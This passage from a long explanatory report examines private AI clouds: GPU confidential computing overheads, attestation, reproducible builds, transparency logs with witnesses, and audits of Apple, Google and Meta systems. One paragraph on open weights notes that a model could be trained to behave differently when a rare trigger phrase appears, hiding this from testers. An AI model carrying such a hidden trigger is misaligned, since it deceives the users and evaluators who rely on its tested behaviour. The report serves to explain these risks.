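| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, range across tests | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software, Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned software, MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
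| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned software, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed. The table divides it by the normal speed, as the other studies do. *OpenPcc*'s figure is low partly because the unprotected service used for comparison sent its requests through the same kind of gateway. The gateway slowed that service too, so the protection added less in percentage terms.

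In confidential mode, the GPU's own calculations hardly slow down. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in running a model, at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300. The losses come from moving data between the processor and the GPU. A single program could normally send data to the GPU at 55 GB per second, but only at 11 GB per second in confidential mode, and even tiny transfers carried a fixed delay. Standard AI software is designed to send many small messages while the GPU is computing. In confidential mode these messages queue, and the GPU sits idle.

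Better software can recover most of the performance lost in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer in this mode, and that a common program for serving models issued about 185 commands in each round of token generation. Bundling the commands and applying patches that let data transfers overlap with computation again brought the loss on a single GPU below 1% in most tests. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in one test by changing a single setting. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-weight model from 287 seconds to 8.4. The slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to remove, which is why eight GPUs lose more performance than four, and why training, which involves a lot of this traffic, loses even more.

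Both Blackwell studies also published unflattering results and traced their causes, even though vendors have an interest in showing that confidential computing slows work only slightly. A company with specialist engineers can probably keep the performance loss to a few percent. For one that rents a single H100 and uses standard software, Wang and colleagues' advice to reserve 15 to 25% extra capacity is more realistic. Planned hardware features should also reduce the loss. Gu and colleagues describe Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO, which would let an approved GPU read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, without the staging buffer.

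Computing on data that stays encrypted throughout would remove the need to trust the hardware, but its overhead is much larger than any of these. *OpenPcc* cites one such system, THOR, which produces about 0.2 tokens a second.

### What a valid report leaves open

A matching measurement does not show that the software is harmless. *OpenPcc* is designed to wipe the question and all working data before the answer leaves the server, but only people who read the code can establish that it does. They also have to confirm that the published code produces the program that the hardware measured. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the provider alone builds the program, others cannot be sure that the provider added nothing to it. Reproducible builds and transparency logs address this problem.

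The client must also check enough of the measurements. *OpenPcc*'s security analysis relies on measurements of the firmware, the kernel and the application, but its description of the prototype client mentions a comparison only for the firmware. Checking measurements taken at start-up also won't detect an attacker who later exploits a bug in the running program, because those measurements stay the same.

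Attestation also doesn't show where the machine is. None of the checks Intel describes covers location, and a genuine processor produces an equally valid report in Frankfurt or on another continent. The woman's phone could confirm exactly which program will handle her question, but this would give her no evidence for the provider's promise that the question stays in Europe.

The machine's location also affects security, because whoever has the machine can physically tamper with it. Intel says that TDX defends against only limited forms of physical attack and does not stop an attacker from physically replaying old memory contents. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes TEEs in general as a defence against software attacks. Limited physical protection is a serious problem when the operator is the party under suspicion, since the operator has the machine in its own building.

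The guarantee covers data only while it is inside the protected area. *OpenPcc*'s gateway cannot read the question, but it can see when each request arrives, its size and which server it is going to. The design adds a relay run by another company to hide the user's network address. Web search is a bigger gap, as it is for a local model. The program may send the woman's symptom to a search engine that has no attested hardware, and the attestation report would be the same whether or not it did.

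## Published code, reproducible builds and transparency logs

Attestation gives the woman's phone a measurement, but *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that the measurement helps only if somebody can match it to source code that people have reviewed.

### From source code to measurement

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, a file of instructions for the processor. The provider then packs the binary with an operating system and other files into the image that the TEE measures at start-up. An outsider who wants to know what the server does has to follow the same route:

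1. Read the published source code.
2. Build it with the same tools and settings, and get exactly the provider's file.
3. Hash the file and work out the measurement that the hardware would record on loading it.
4. Compare the result with the measurement in the running server's attestation report.

If nobody has read the code, outsiders know exactly which program is running but not what it does. If outsiders can't rebuild the program file from the published code, the provider could publish harmless code and run something else. Without an attestation report to compare their build with, outsiders may have studied a program that no server uses.

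The hash also has to cover everything that affects the program's behaviour. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed Google's private AI cloud for the security firm NCC Group in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025). They could not immediately tell whether some programs relied on configuration files that Google's log did not track. Another security firm, Trail of Bits, reviewed the private AI cloud behind WhatsApp's AI features in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). It found that the hash for a set of model files covered their contents but not their names, so two different arrangements of the same files could have the same hash.

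### Getting the same file twice

Rebuilding the provider's file is usually the hardest step. The glossary entry *Reproducible Build* from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code can recreate bit-for-bit identical files. Ordinary builds fail this test for mundane reasons. Nesbitt (2026), in *Reproducible builds in language package managers*, explains that compilers often write the name of the programmer's folder into the binary, so two people building the same code in different folders get different files. Language settings can also change the output, and a computer that builds several parts at once may finish them in a different order. Any remaining difference changes the file's hash, and the hash doesn't show whether the cause was a folder name or a backdoor.

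Large projects can make their builds reproducible. The tools for the programming language Go have been fully reproducible since August 2023, according to Nesbitt, after a team removed ten causes of variation between builds. The project now checks this every night, and Andrew Ayer, an outside developer, has also verified builds. A private AI cloud has more to rebuild, since its image contains a whole operating system as well as the provider's own programs. In late 2025, neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds for their private AI clouds.

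A company whose builds aren't yet reproducible can offer build provenance, a signed record from an automated build system that identifies the version of the source code used. Trail of Bits recommended that Meta also require approval from two engineers on separate teams before it publishes a hash. These measures make it harder for one dishonest employee to tamper with the software, but outsiders still have to trust the company's build system.

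With a reproducible build, several independent parties can each build the program and publish the resulting hash. An attacker would have to compromise most of them, or a tool they all use, such as the compiler. Agreement among the hashes shows that the file matches the code, but the code may still contain an unnoticed flaw.

### A log built as a tree of hashes

The phone still needs a list of measurements to accept. If the provider sends this list to each phone separately, it could add an extra entry to the list it sends to one user's phone. A transparency log prevents this by giving everyone the same public list. The log's operator can add entries but cannot secretly remove any. Browsers already rely on such logs to expose false website certificates. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe the design in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* and note that it works for any kind of data. According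 to NCC Group's *Meta Whatsapp Message Summarization Service* (2025), the log for WhatsApp's message summaries covers the hashes of the instructions given to the model as well as the software images.

Suppose a log has four entries, whose hashes are A, B, C and D. The operator hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results:

AB = hash(A, B)

CD = hash(C, D)

root = hash(AB, CD)

The operator signs the root and publishes it. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends the phone just two hashes, D and AB. The phone computes C from the measurement in the attestation report. It then calculates hash(C, D) to get CD, calculates hash(AB, CD), and checks that the result equals the signed root. To pass this check with a program that isn't in the log, a forger would have to find different inputs that give the same hash.

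Each doubling of a transparency log adds one level to its Merkle tree and one hash to the proof that an entry is in the log. A log of about a million (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, and a log of about a billion needs 30. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a phone can check one entry among about a million with a 640-byte proof, whereas the full list of hashes would be about 32 MB.

A similar calculation, called a consistency proof, shows that today's log begins with exactly the entries it had yesterday. For a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes. If the operator had deleted or altered an old entry, the hashes would not reproduce yesterday's root.

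### What witnesses add

Both proofs depend on the root, which comes from the log's operator. A dishonest operator could show the woman's phone a tree with an extra entry and show researchers a tree without it, and each tree would pass every check. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* leaves this problem, known as a split view, unsolved and says that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

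Trail of Bits raised the same concern about WhatsApp's log, which the internet company Cloudflare keeps. The log's records were signed but not linked to each other by hashes, so Cloudflare and Meta together could have rewritten its history. Two researchers who wanted to check that they had seen the same log would have had to compare every record. Trail of Bits rated the finding informational because collusion between the two companies was outside the scope of its review. Meta replied that an attack would need both companies and that future versions would not require trusting a third party.

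A witness is an outside organisation that watches for split views. It remembers the last root it saw and asks for a consistency proof whenever the operator produces a new root. If the proof holds, the witness adds its own signature. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for such logs, has clients check for signatures from enough witnesses before trusting an inclusion proof.

Suppose the phone and the researchers who monitor the log each require signatures from three of the same five named witnesses. Any two groups of three chosen from five share at least one member. The operator could therefore show the phone and the researchers different trees only if a shared witness signed both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If the phone and the researchers relied on entirely separate groups of witnesses, the operator could show each group a different tree without any witness doing anything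 wrong.

The witnesses' signatures can travel with the inclusion proof, so the phone doesn't have to contact the log, and somebody who controls the phone's Wi-Fi can't show it a false version. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who works on these newer logs, contrasts them with the web's certificate logs, where a browser accepts a signed timestamp instead of checking the inclusion proof. A witness checks that the operator has only added to the log, but doesn't examine the software, so it will sign for a log full of malicious programs.

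### How a log protects one targeted user

Suppose someone at the provider wants to read one woman's questions. He builds a version of the server software that saves them and routes her requests to it. The altered software has a new measurement. If her phone refuses any measurement that isn't in the log, he must either give up or add his version to a public list that researchers monitor. Apple promised this protection for its private AI cloud in 2024. Willison (2024) quotes the company as saying that devices will send data only to servers that can prove they are "running publicly listed software".

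The log guarantees that everyone can see the same set of programs, but a single program can handle different users' data differently. A release for all users might contain a line that copies questions from only one account, and someone inspecting the code would have to spot it. Many private AI clouds therefore also try to hide from the server whose question it is answering.

A log also helps people detect bad releases but doesn't prevent them. The operator adds whatever the provider submits, and phones will accept it immediately. If a researcher discovers a backdoor three weeks later, the provider already has three weeks of users' questions. Trail of Bits describes the standard that WhatsApp's system aims for as "eventual transparency", meaning that malicious code may be present as long as somebody will probably discover it eventually. The risk of discovery deters a company with a reputation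 to protect, but it is a weaker deterrent for an employee who is about to leave or an intruder who needs access for only one night.

Old releases stay in the log and their inclusion proofs remain valid, so the phone needs a separate rule, such as a minimum version number, to reject releases with known security holes.

### Source code, binaries or only hashes

Companies publish different amounts about the software in their logs, and the word "transparency" covers all of the options below.

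| What the provider publishes | What an outsider can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Only hashes | How many releases there were and when; whether two servers ran the same one | What any of them does |
| Binaries | How the program behaves in tests, and what its instructions do if an expert takes it apart | Whether a well-hidden backdoor escaped the experts |
| Source code without a reproducible build | What the programmers say the program does, including honest mistakes | Whether the servers run that code |
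| Source code with a reproducible build | What the code behind a given measurement does | Flaws that readers missed, or a compromised build tool |

Even on its own, a published hash stops the provider from passing off an altered copy if a court or an auditor later demands the software that ran on a certain day, because the copy wouldn't match the hash. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company publishes hashes of its server programs before they handle any traffic, and calls this a first step. Anderson and colleagues found that only Google, and auditors it gave internal access, could use the hashes to check whether the system had been compromised.

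Researchers can do much more with published binaries. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac download each release, run it in a virtual machine, send requests to a demonstration model and modify the software to see how it reacts. Examining the binary also avoids the problem of matching source code to the program, because the binary is the file the servers load. But machine instructions are slow to read. Trail of Bits warned that changing a single instruction in one file could be enough to create a backdoor in WhatsApp's system, and considered it infeasible for independent reviewers to detect malicious behaviour without the source code. Apple also publishes source code for some security-critical parts, under a licence that limits its use.

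Providers can also show reviewers more than they show the public. Meta logs only the hashes of its model weights and prompts for WhatsApp, and lets reviewers it has hired examine the contents under a non-disclosure agreement. This keeps trade secrets from competitors, but the public has to trust reviewers who work for Meta and may not be free to describe everything they saw.

### What open weights show

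Publishing a model's weights resembles publishing a binary more than publishing source code. Anyone with enough computer memory can run the model, test it and retrain it. If a cloud server's measurement also covers the hash of the weights, a user can confirm that the server loaded the same model that outsiders have tested. Rounding the weights to save memory changes the hash, so a provider that does this must also publish the rounded files or a rounding procedure that others can repeat.

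A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can review the way they would review code. Testers can try many questions, but if someone has trained the model to behave differently when the input contains a rare phrase, tests that omit the phrase won't reveal that behavior.

Open weights also leave the training data unknown. A newspaper that suspects a developer of using its articles can prompt the model to continue one of them. If the model reproduces a long passage word for word, that passage was almost certainly in the training data. Failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because models don't memorise most of their training data.

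A model's nearest equivalent to source code is its training data together with the training program. Most developers of open-weight models keep the data private. Even an outsider who had all of it could not easily rebuild the model, as Ayer did with Go, because repeating the training of a large model would cost about as much as the original run. The two runs would probably produce different results anyway, because chips that divide up the work may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

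### Standards in progress

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, does much of the work on common rules. It published its general architecture for remote attestation in 2023, and newer drafts specify details that auditors have found providers getting wrong. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) recommends the scheme in one of these drafts, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*. The scheme ties an attestation report to one encrypted connection so that an attacker can't reuse the report on another.

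Google's response to the NCC Group review refers to a different draft, on how providers should describe their own openness. Laurie, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability*, all of whom work at Google, start from the point that attestation alone doesn't convey how far outsiders can inspect or rebuild the software. They call a claim highly falsifiable if an evaluator could readily find a counterexample to it. Their draft defines five levels of evidence:

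- **Level 1:** the program's hash is in a public log that witnesses can check.
- **Level 2:** outsiders can also run the program in a test environment.
- **Level 3:** the complete source code is public.
- **Level 4:** the build is also reproducible, with a signed record of how it was made.
- **Level 5:** a computer has checked a mathematical proof about the protocol or the software.

The provider rates each part of its system and must report the lowest rating as the level for the whole, which stops it from advertising one open component while hiding the rest. Independent evaluators can then check the ratings. Level 1 is called "Public Binary & Log", although its stated requirement is only a published hash. The definition of level 5 does not mention source code or a reproducible build, so a proof about a protocol on paper could apparently outrank a program that anyone can rebuild. The version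 of 16 September 2026 is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed.

The IETF is also working on standards for the logs. Its steering group, the IESG, has approved an architecture called SCITT for recording signed statements about products in a supply chain, including software. The IETF's text compares registering a statement to having a document notarised. The common interface that would let different companies' services work together, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), was still a draft in May 2026, at its tenth revision. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (IETF, 2026), a draft from July, would build inclusion proofs and outside signatures into website certificates. If browser makers adopt it, many more organisations would have a reason to run witnesses, and AI providers could use those witnesses too.

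### Who reads the code

A common objection is that public code protects nobody unless competent people examine it, and the professional reviews suggest that this takes a lot of work. Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on Google's system, with Google's staff available to answer questions. Anderson and colleagues still found the code for its encrypted connections complex and "challenging to navigate", and they had time for only a light review of more than 370 internal services that the system could contact. A volunteer would have less time and no access to Google's staff.

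Trail of Bits put 12 weeks of effort into reviewing WhatsApp's system and reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. This supports publishing code, since capable reviewers found serious problems when they had access. But the firm also thought that, in the version it first examined, one engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's own security staff would be highly unlikely to discover. A transparency log does little to deter an insider who expects such code to go unnoticed.

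Providers can make reviewing their code more worthwhile. Apple offers up to $1 million for an attack that lets an intruder run code on its private AI cloud with any privileges they choose, and up to $250,000 for one that exposes a user's request. Meta has considered separating its applications from the operating system so that reviewers would not have to re-examine both whenever one changed. Trail of Bits warned that this could weaken attestation, because an application that escaped its compartment might be able to falsify the measurements that users rely on.

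The log records a hash of each release the provider ships, so a researcher or a court can examine a release years after it was in use, provided that somebody has kept the file as well as its hash.

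## Private AI clouds in use and what outside reviewers found

Apple, Google and Meta each run a private AI cloud for consumers. All three combine attested servers with records of the software those servers run, but they differ in who makes the chips, who checks the attestation and how much outsiders can examine. These differences largely determine whether users are protected only against the company's employees or also against the company itself.

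A rogue employee has limited access and has to avoid being noticed by colleagues. The company can stop him by encrypting memory, removing administrators' tools and requiring two people to approve each change. But the company as a whole can overrule these safeguards, because it writes the software on both the server and the phone and can tell its staff to approve a change. A court can also compel the company to act, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. To protect users from the company, somebody outside it has to control part of the system, or at least be able to detect when the company changes it.

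### Apple's five requirements

Apple announced its service in June 2024, for requests that are too demanding for a phone's own model. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements:

- **Stateless computation.** The server may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep nothing afterwards, even in logs. Each server creates new random storage keys when it restarts and never saves the old ones, so nobody can read what an earlier session wrote to disk.
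- **Enforceable guarantees.** Privacy must depend on technical limits instead of rules for staff. For example, the load balancers that distribute requests never hold the keys to decrypt them.
- **No privileged runtime access.** Staff must have no special way in, even during an outage. The servers have no remote-login or debugging tools, and can send out only logs and metrics that Apple specified in advance.
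- **Non-targetability.** An attacker must not be able to go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system, which somebody would probably notice.
- **Verifiable transparency.** Researchers must be able to check the other guarantees and confirm that the software they examined is the software in use.

A program listed in a public transparency log could still treat one person's questions differently. Non-targetability addresses this weakness. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address from Apple. The phone then encrypts each request for a small group of servers, and the load balancer that suggests the group has no information identifying the phone's owner. An attacker who controlled one server could decrypt only a small share of requests, and could not steer a particular person's medical question to that server.

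Apple also has to restrict the service to its own customers without learning which customer sent which question. Like Google, it uses blind signatures for this. In simplified form, Apple has a public key made up of two numbers, n and e, and a private key d. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by n, and the keys are chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the same number. The phone picks a random token m and a random mask r:

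phone sends: m × rᵉ

Apple returns: (m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r

phone divides by r and keeps: mᵈ

The phone now has Apple's valid signature on m, although Apple saw only the masked number. When the phone later presents the token, Apple can confirm that the signature is its own but can't tell whom it signed the token for.

Apple designs the chips for the servers in its own data centres. It says it photographs each server's components at high resolution during manufacture, seals the machine with a tamper switch and inspects it again on arrival, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple then issues the server a certificate, and phones will not send data to a server without one. These steps make it hard for a supplier or a lone employee to install a modified machine. They do less to constrain Apple, which designs the chips, runs the inspection and issues the certificate.

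Apple promises to publish every production software image within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the relevant updates are out. Phones can send requests to servers running a release before its image is published, so the release could handle users' questions for up to three months before outsiders could examine the image.

### An academic study of Apple's service

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to reverse-engineer the software that connects Apple's devices to the service. The researchers, from the Hasso Plattner Institute, TU Darmstadt and the IMDEA Networks Institute, presented it at WiSec 2026, an academic security conference. It was university research, not an audit commissioned by Apple.

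Outsiders can't rebuild Apple's programs from source code, so the team studied them by watching them run on a Mac and on an iPhone for security research. They found that Apple's devices follow the published protocol. In macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting ran on the device, while summarizing selected text and suggesting email replies used Apple's servers. The system chose between the two without telling the user, and it had no setting to allow only local processing. The team also claims that switching on Apple Intelligence sends all of a user's emails to the cloud for summaries. This is probably an overstatement, because in their own list of features, Mail's automatic previews run locally.

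The problems they found were in the tokens. Each device gets a long-lived token that shows it may use the service, and exchanges it for batches of one-time tokens, one for each request. Dittmar and colleagues reported several differences from what the names, the documentation or the published code would lead a reader to expect:

- Apple calculates part of each one-time token from the long-lived token and an extra random value. Anyone who holds all three can tell which requests came from the same device.
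- The servers accepted one-time tokens together with a long-lived token from another device, although Apple's documentation described a check that should have prevented this.
- The servers accepted the same one-time token between two and five times.
- The servers did not check the signature on the long-lived token, although the published source code contains that check.

None of these flaws let the team read another person's question. The link between tokens matters most for privacy, but Apple sends all three values only to the server that processes the request, which already sees the question. The flaw would help an attacker who had taken over a server connect several questions from one device, but the attacker still wouldn't have the user's name unless the questions revealed it. The other three flaws mainly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service and how often.

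Someone who read Apple's source code would have wrongly concluded that the servers in use verify these signatures. The check was apparently present but switched off, so even a reproducible build might not have revealed that the servers were skipping it.

The team also built a chat program on top of the service to test the model. In a talk on 30 June 2026, Dittmar and colleagues reported more than 40,000 requests over about 20 hours of continuous testing. The answers did not depend on earlier requests, which is consistent with Apple's promise to keep nothing but only weak evidence for it, since a server could store every question without using any of them in later answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored lower than Apple had published, even with the same prompting method. The leading model at the time scored at least 16.7% higher, so users who chose Apple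 for privacy gave up some accuracy.

The researchers reported all their findings to Apple before publication. According to their talk, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks. The benchmark tests ended in early March 2026, before Apple began using Google's data centres, so the study does not show how the service behaves there.

Outsiders have also found at least one flaw on the server side. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the main public catalogue of software flaws, describes a fault in how Apple's server software handled paths. An attacker with a privileged position on the network might have used it to leak sensitive information. Apple fixed it with stricter validation. Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026), which appears to cover the same case, reports that Apple paid the researcher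 Drinor Selmanaj for a flaw that allowed file changes with full system privileges. The flaw also let an attacker redirect telemetry, the operational data that servers send out, which Apple's design relies on controlling strictly. The case supports Apple's decision to open the software to researchers and pay them, but it shows that two years of public inspection had not removed every serious flaw.

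### Apple's expansion to Google Cloud

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that its private cloud would, for the first time, run in another company's data centres. Apple had built its new models with technology behind Google's Gemini models. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use, run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. The servers also have Google's Titan security chip and Intel processors with TDX. Apple continues to run its own servers alongside them, according to InfoQ (2026).

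Google's staff now have physical access to machines that process Apple users' questions. To protect those questions from them, Apple says it uses confidential computing and also requires every layer of software on the machine, including the host system outside the confidential virtual machine, to be publicly inspectable and closed to administrators. Decryption keys are kept in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no input from outside. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so Google cannot substitute its own.

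Apple added two protections against tampered hardware. The first is an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service, which should make it hard to add a tampered server unnoticed. In its announcement, Apple calls the ledger cryptographically verifiable but does not say whether outsiders can read it. The second applies wherever a compromised component could leak user data. There, the attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so that stealing or misusing one vendor's signing key isn't enough to forge it. Apple doesn't name the pairs, but Intel, NVIDIA and Google all supply relevant parts. Since Google also operates the data centre, users benefit most where at least one of the two roots belongs to another company.

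In this respect, the Google Cloud servers may protect users from Apple better than Apple's own servers do, because Apple would need other companies' help to forge a report there. Apple itself designs the chip that signs the report on its own servers. It could still approve harmful software for Google Cloud, but it has promised to publish every program for inspection there too.

Apple said in June that the Google Cloud service would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. It promised an updated security guide and details of the research programme later in the year. But in Google's announcement three days later, senior engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) wrote that the platform already met Apple's security, confidentiality and transparency goals.

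It is unclear whether all the protections are in place. In July, InfoQ still described the service as a preview and the guide's update as planned. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded a large revision of Apple's guide on 7 July. ConductAtlas's copy of the new topic list includes speech synthesis and the analysis of home security video, but has no entry for Google Cloud, Intel or NVIDIA. Apple may have added material on them since. If it has not, researchers have only a short announcement to compare with the system.

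The new list also describes an agent that uses tools and converses over a lasting connection with "bounded cross-request state", meaning that the service now carries some information from one request to the next. Apple's 2024 requirement was that no user data remain after the response. A conversation needs some memory, but researchers must now establish how long it lasts and whether the limits hold, which is harder than confirming that nothing remains.

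In July, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reported that Apple had begun to show users a message for features that use Google Cloud. InfoQ noted that the companies had not disclosed which of Google's regions were involved, so a user in Frankfurt can't learn from the message where her question goes.

### Google Private AI Compute

Google launched its own service in November 2025, using Gemini models on its own TPU chips. MacRumors' *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025) quotes the company as promising "the same security and privacy assurances you expect from on-device processing". Google paid NCC Group to review the service. In the firm's public report, Anderson and colleagues explain how a phone decides that it can trust a server:

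1. The phone encrypts the connection so that only the holder of a particular private key can read it. The matching public key comes with Google's software.
2. Keystore, a Google system, holds the private key and uses it only for servers that present a valid authorisation token.
3. Borg Prime, the central system that assigns work across Google's network, issues the token after it has checked the server's attestation report.

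Google's own system therefore makes the decisive check on the attestation, and the phone relies on the result. In Apple's and Meta's designs, the user's device compares the server's measurements with the public log before it sends anything. Google's design protects users well against a hacked server or a rogue administrator, because either would still have to get past Borg Prime. It offers little protection if Google decides to make Borg Prime approve a different program.

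Google also tries to hide who is asking. Requests pass through relays run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which see the phone's network address but can't read the prompt. Phones use blind-signed tokens and set up a new session for each prompt, so Google shouldn't be able to tell whether two prompts came from the same person.

NCC Group devoted 21 of its 100 person-days to the overall architecture, 20 to encryption and attestation, 44 to other components and 15 to the public report. The scope excluded the AMD-based platform that isolates most of the servers, the phone apps that use the service, and the code of ALTS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's servers. The consultants did check that the servers used ALTS correctly. The review supports the design, but it leaves open whether the isolation works and whether an app sends its data only to this service.

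The reviewers reported 11 findings. The summary describes the most notable ones as low in risk or hard to exploit, but the full table rates three as medium, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium findings concerned messages that could exhaust a program's memory, which might interrupt the service without exposing anyone's data. Google said it was fixing both.

The third medium finding concerns privacy. A phone has to obtain a token shortly before it sends a question, so an insider who could see when both happened might match them, particularly if few people were using the service or the request was unusually large. Google replied that the number of simultaneous users hides these patterns. Anderson and colleagues agreed that heavy use made the attack much harder, but still considered timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system, because a single insider might be able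 to attempt it, probably without being noticed.

The reviewers rated as informational the risk that Google and a relay company could cooperate to connect a question with a network address. Doing so would breach the relay company's contract and damage both firms' reputations, so the reviewers thought the most likely cause would be legal compulsion, such as a court order. They expected that Google's plans to let outsiders verify the running software would make even compelled cooperation detectable.

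Even reviewers working for Google could not check everything themselves. They lacked permission to check directly that a crashing program would not save a copy of its memory, so they watched over a shared screen while Google's staff crashed three programs. Google said that only those three programs handled users' raw data, which the reviewers could not feasibly confirm. They also had to rely on Google's assurance that error messages contained no private data. Google later explained that its systems remove such data automatically, and acknowledged that bugs in this process were possible.

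Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google had strictly limited the risk of exposing user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". By their account, Google could have Borg Prime authorise a server program that secretly copied questions, or it could build a leak into the TPU. They considered this power unavoidable because a chip has to read the data it works on. Computing on encrypted data, or splitting each task among independent companies, would avoid the problem, but these methods can so far handle only simple tasks, and they estimated that AI tasks are millions to billions of times too demanding for them.

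This argument shows that users have to trust whoever makes the hardware, but the hardware maker could be a different company from the one providing the service. If Google ran Gemini on another firm's chips and let phones check the attestation themselves, it could not forge the evidence alone. That might cost more, and Google would still have the machines in its own buildings. The reviewers knew of no "commercially reasonable" protection that Google had left out, which does not rule out a stronger design like this one.

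Google said in its response that later releases would let experts inspect the attestation evidence from both phone and server. It also promised further audits and rewards for people who find flaws. Of these measures, inspection would do the most to protect users from Google itself, because outsiders could check Borg Prime's decisions instead of having to trust them. Pixel owners can already see in their network logs when the phone has used the service, but not what the server did with the request.

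### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. A cloud model also has to read a chat to summarise it, so Meta built Private Processing to allow this without giving itself access. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical white paper that Meta has since updated twice, says that using the feature must not make messages available to Meta, WhatsApp or anyone else. The feature is optional, and members of a chat can use a privacy setting to stop others from sharing its messages with Meta's AI.

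The servers use AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, so Meta does not make the chips that sign the attestation reports. The WhatsApp app checks each report and compares the measurements with signed entries from Cloudflare's log. As in Apple's design, a relay run by another company hides the user's network address. The servers have no database, and the model's working memory lasts only as long as the request, so the phone resends the whole conversation with each follow-up question.

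Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before launch. In its public account, the firm doesn't say who paid for the review, but Meta almost certainly commissioned it, since the firm reported to Meta and Meta wrote justifications for the problems it left unfixed. The audit found 28 issues. Meta fixed 16, partly fixed four, and deliberately left the other eight, which were all of low or informational severity.

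Trail of Bits describes four of the flaws in detail. Each could have let a server pass the app's checks while somebody read the messages.

| Type of flaw | What it put at risk | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement | An insider could have changed what the program did without changing the measurement | The server now accepts only settings in a safe format and rejects dangerous ones |
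| The measurement left out tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system | The host could have given a false device access to protected memory | A new start-up program verifies the tables, so a change to them alters the measurement |
| The app believed the firmware's own statement of its security version | A server with old, vulnerable firmware could have passed as up to date | The app reads the version from a certificate signed by AMD |
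| The attestation report contained nothing unique to the connection | Someone who broke into one server could have reused its report indefinitely | Each report now includes a fresh random number from the app |

The last two are failures in basic checks of the firmware version and the nonce, which any attestation client should make. Despite its resources, Meta got both wrong in a product it was about to release to WhatsApp's users. Trail of Bits expects that other systems built on trusted hardware will contain similar mistakes. It attributes Meta's mistakes to the implementation rather than to the idea of trusted hardware, and thinks such systems can protect privacy if their builders take enough care over details.

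The audit was valuable because these flaws would have been hard to notice from outside, as the app would have shown a valid attestation in every case. NCC Group separately reviewed the message-summary service and published its report in 2025. Both reviews describe Meta's software as it was in 2025, but Meta says it now releases a new base image for the servers every week.

According to the third version of Meta's white paper, dated 20 October 2026, the app still has AMD's root key and minimum firmware versions built in, and still requires its own random number in each report. Meta also logs the identities of the processors it has authorised. This responds to another Trail of Bits concern, that AMD's technology does not fully protect against advanced physical attacks, so it is important to control which processors the app trusts. An attacker who extracted a key from a genuine AMD chip could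 use it to impersonate a WhatsApp server only if Meta had listed that chip.

Meta can now also withdraw a bad release quickly. It publishes a list of revoked software every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after 24 hours, so a server that hides the latest list should fail the app's checks within a day. Approvals also expire, after weeks for the base image and months for models.

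The weakness that Trail of Bits found in Cloudflare's log remains. According to a footnote in the white paper, the log is still a simple list rather than a tree of hashes, so Meta has not yet delivered the version that would work without trusting a third party.

In the white paper, Meta commits to releasing its server programs only to "eligible researchers", sometimes after a delay of around 90 days while suppliers fix security problems. An outside researcher may be able to establish that a server program stores nothing, but not what Meta has told the model to do with a chat, because the models and their hidden instructions stay private.

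### OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller providers

The makers of the most widely used chatbots have so far offered less. OpenAI has announced client-side encryption only as a long-term plan, and the reference design that Anthropic co-wrote is not a service customers can use. Dittmar and colleagues contrast Apple, which deletes requests, with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which they say keep chat histories and use them to improve their models. Some customers can opt out of this or sign a zero-retention agreement, but they get no attestation report to confirm that the company complies.

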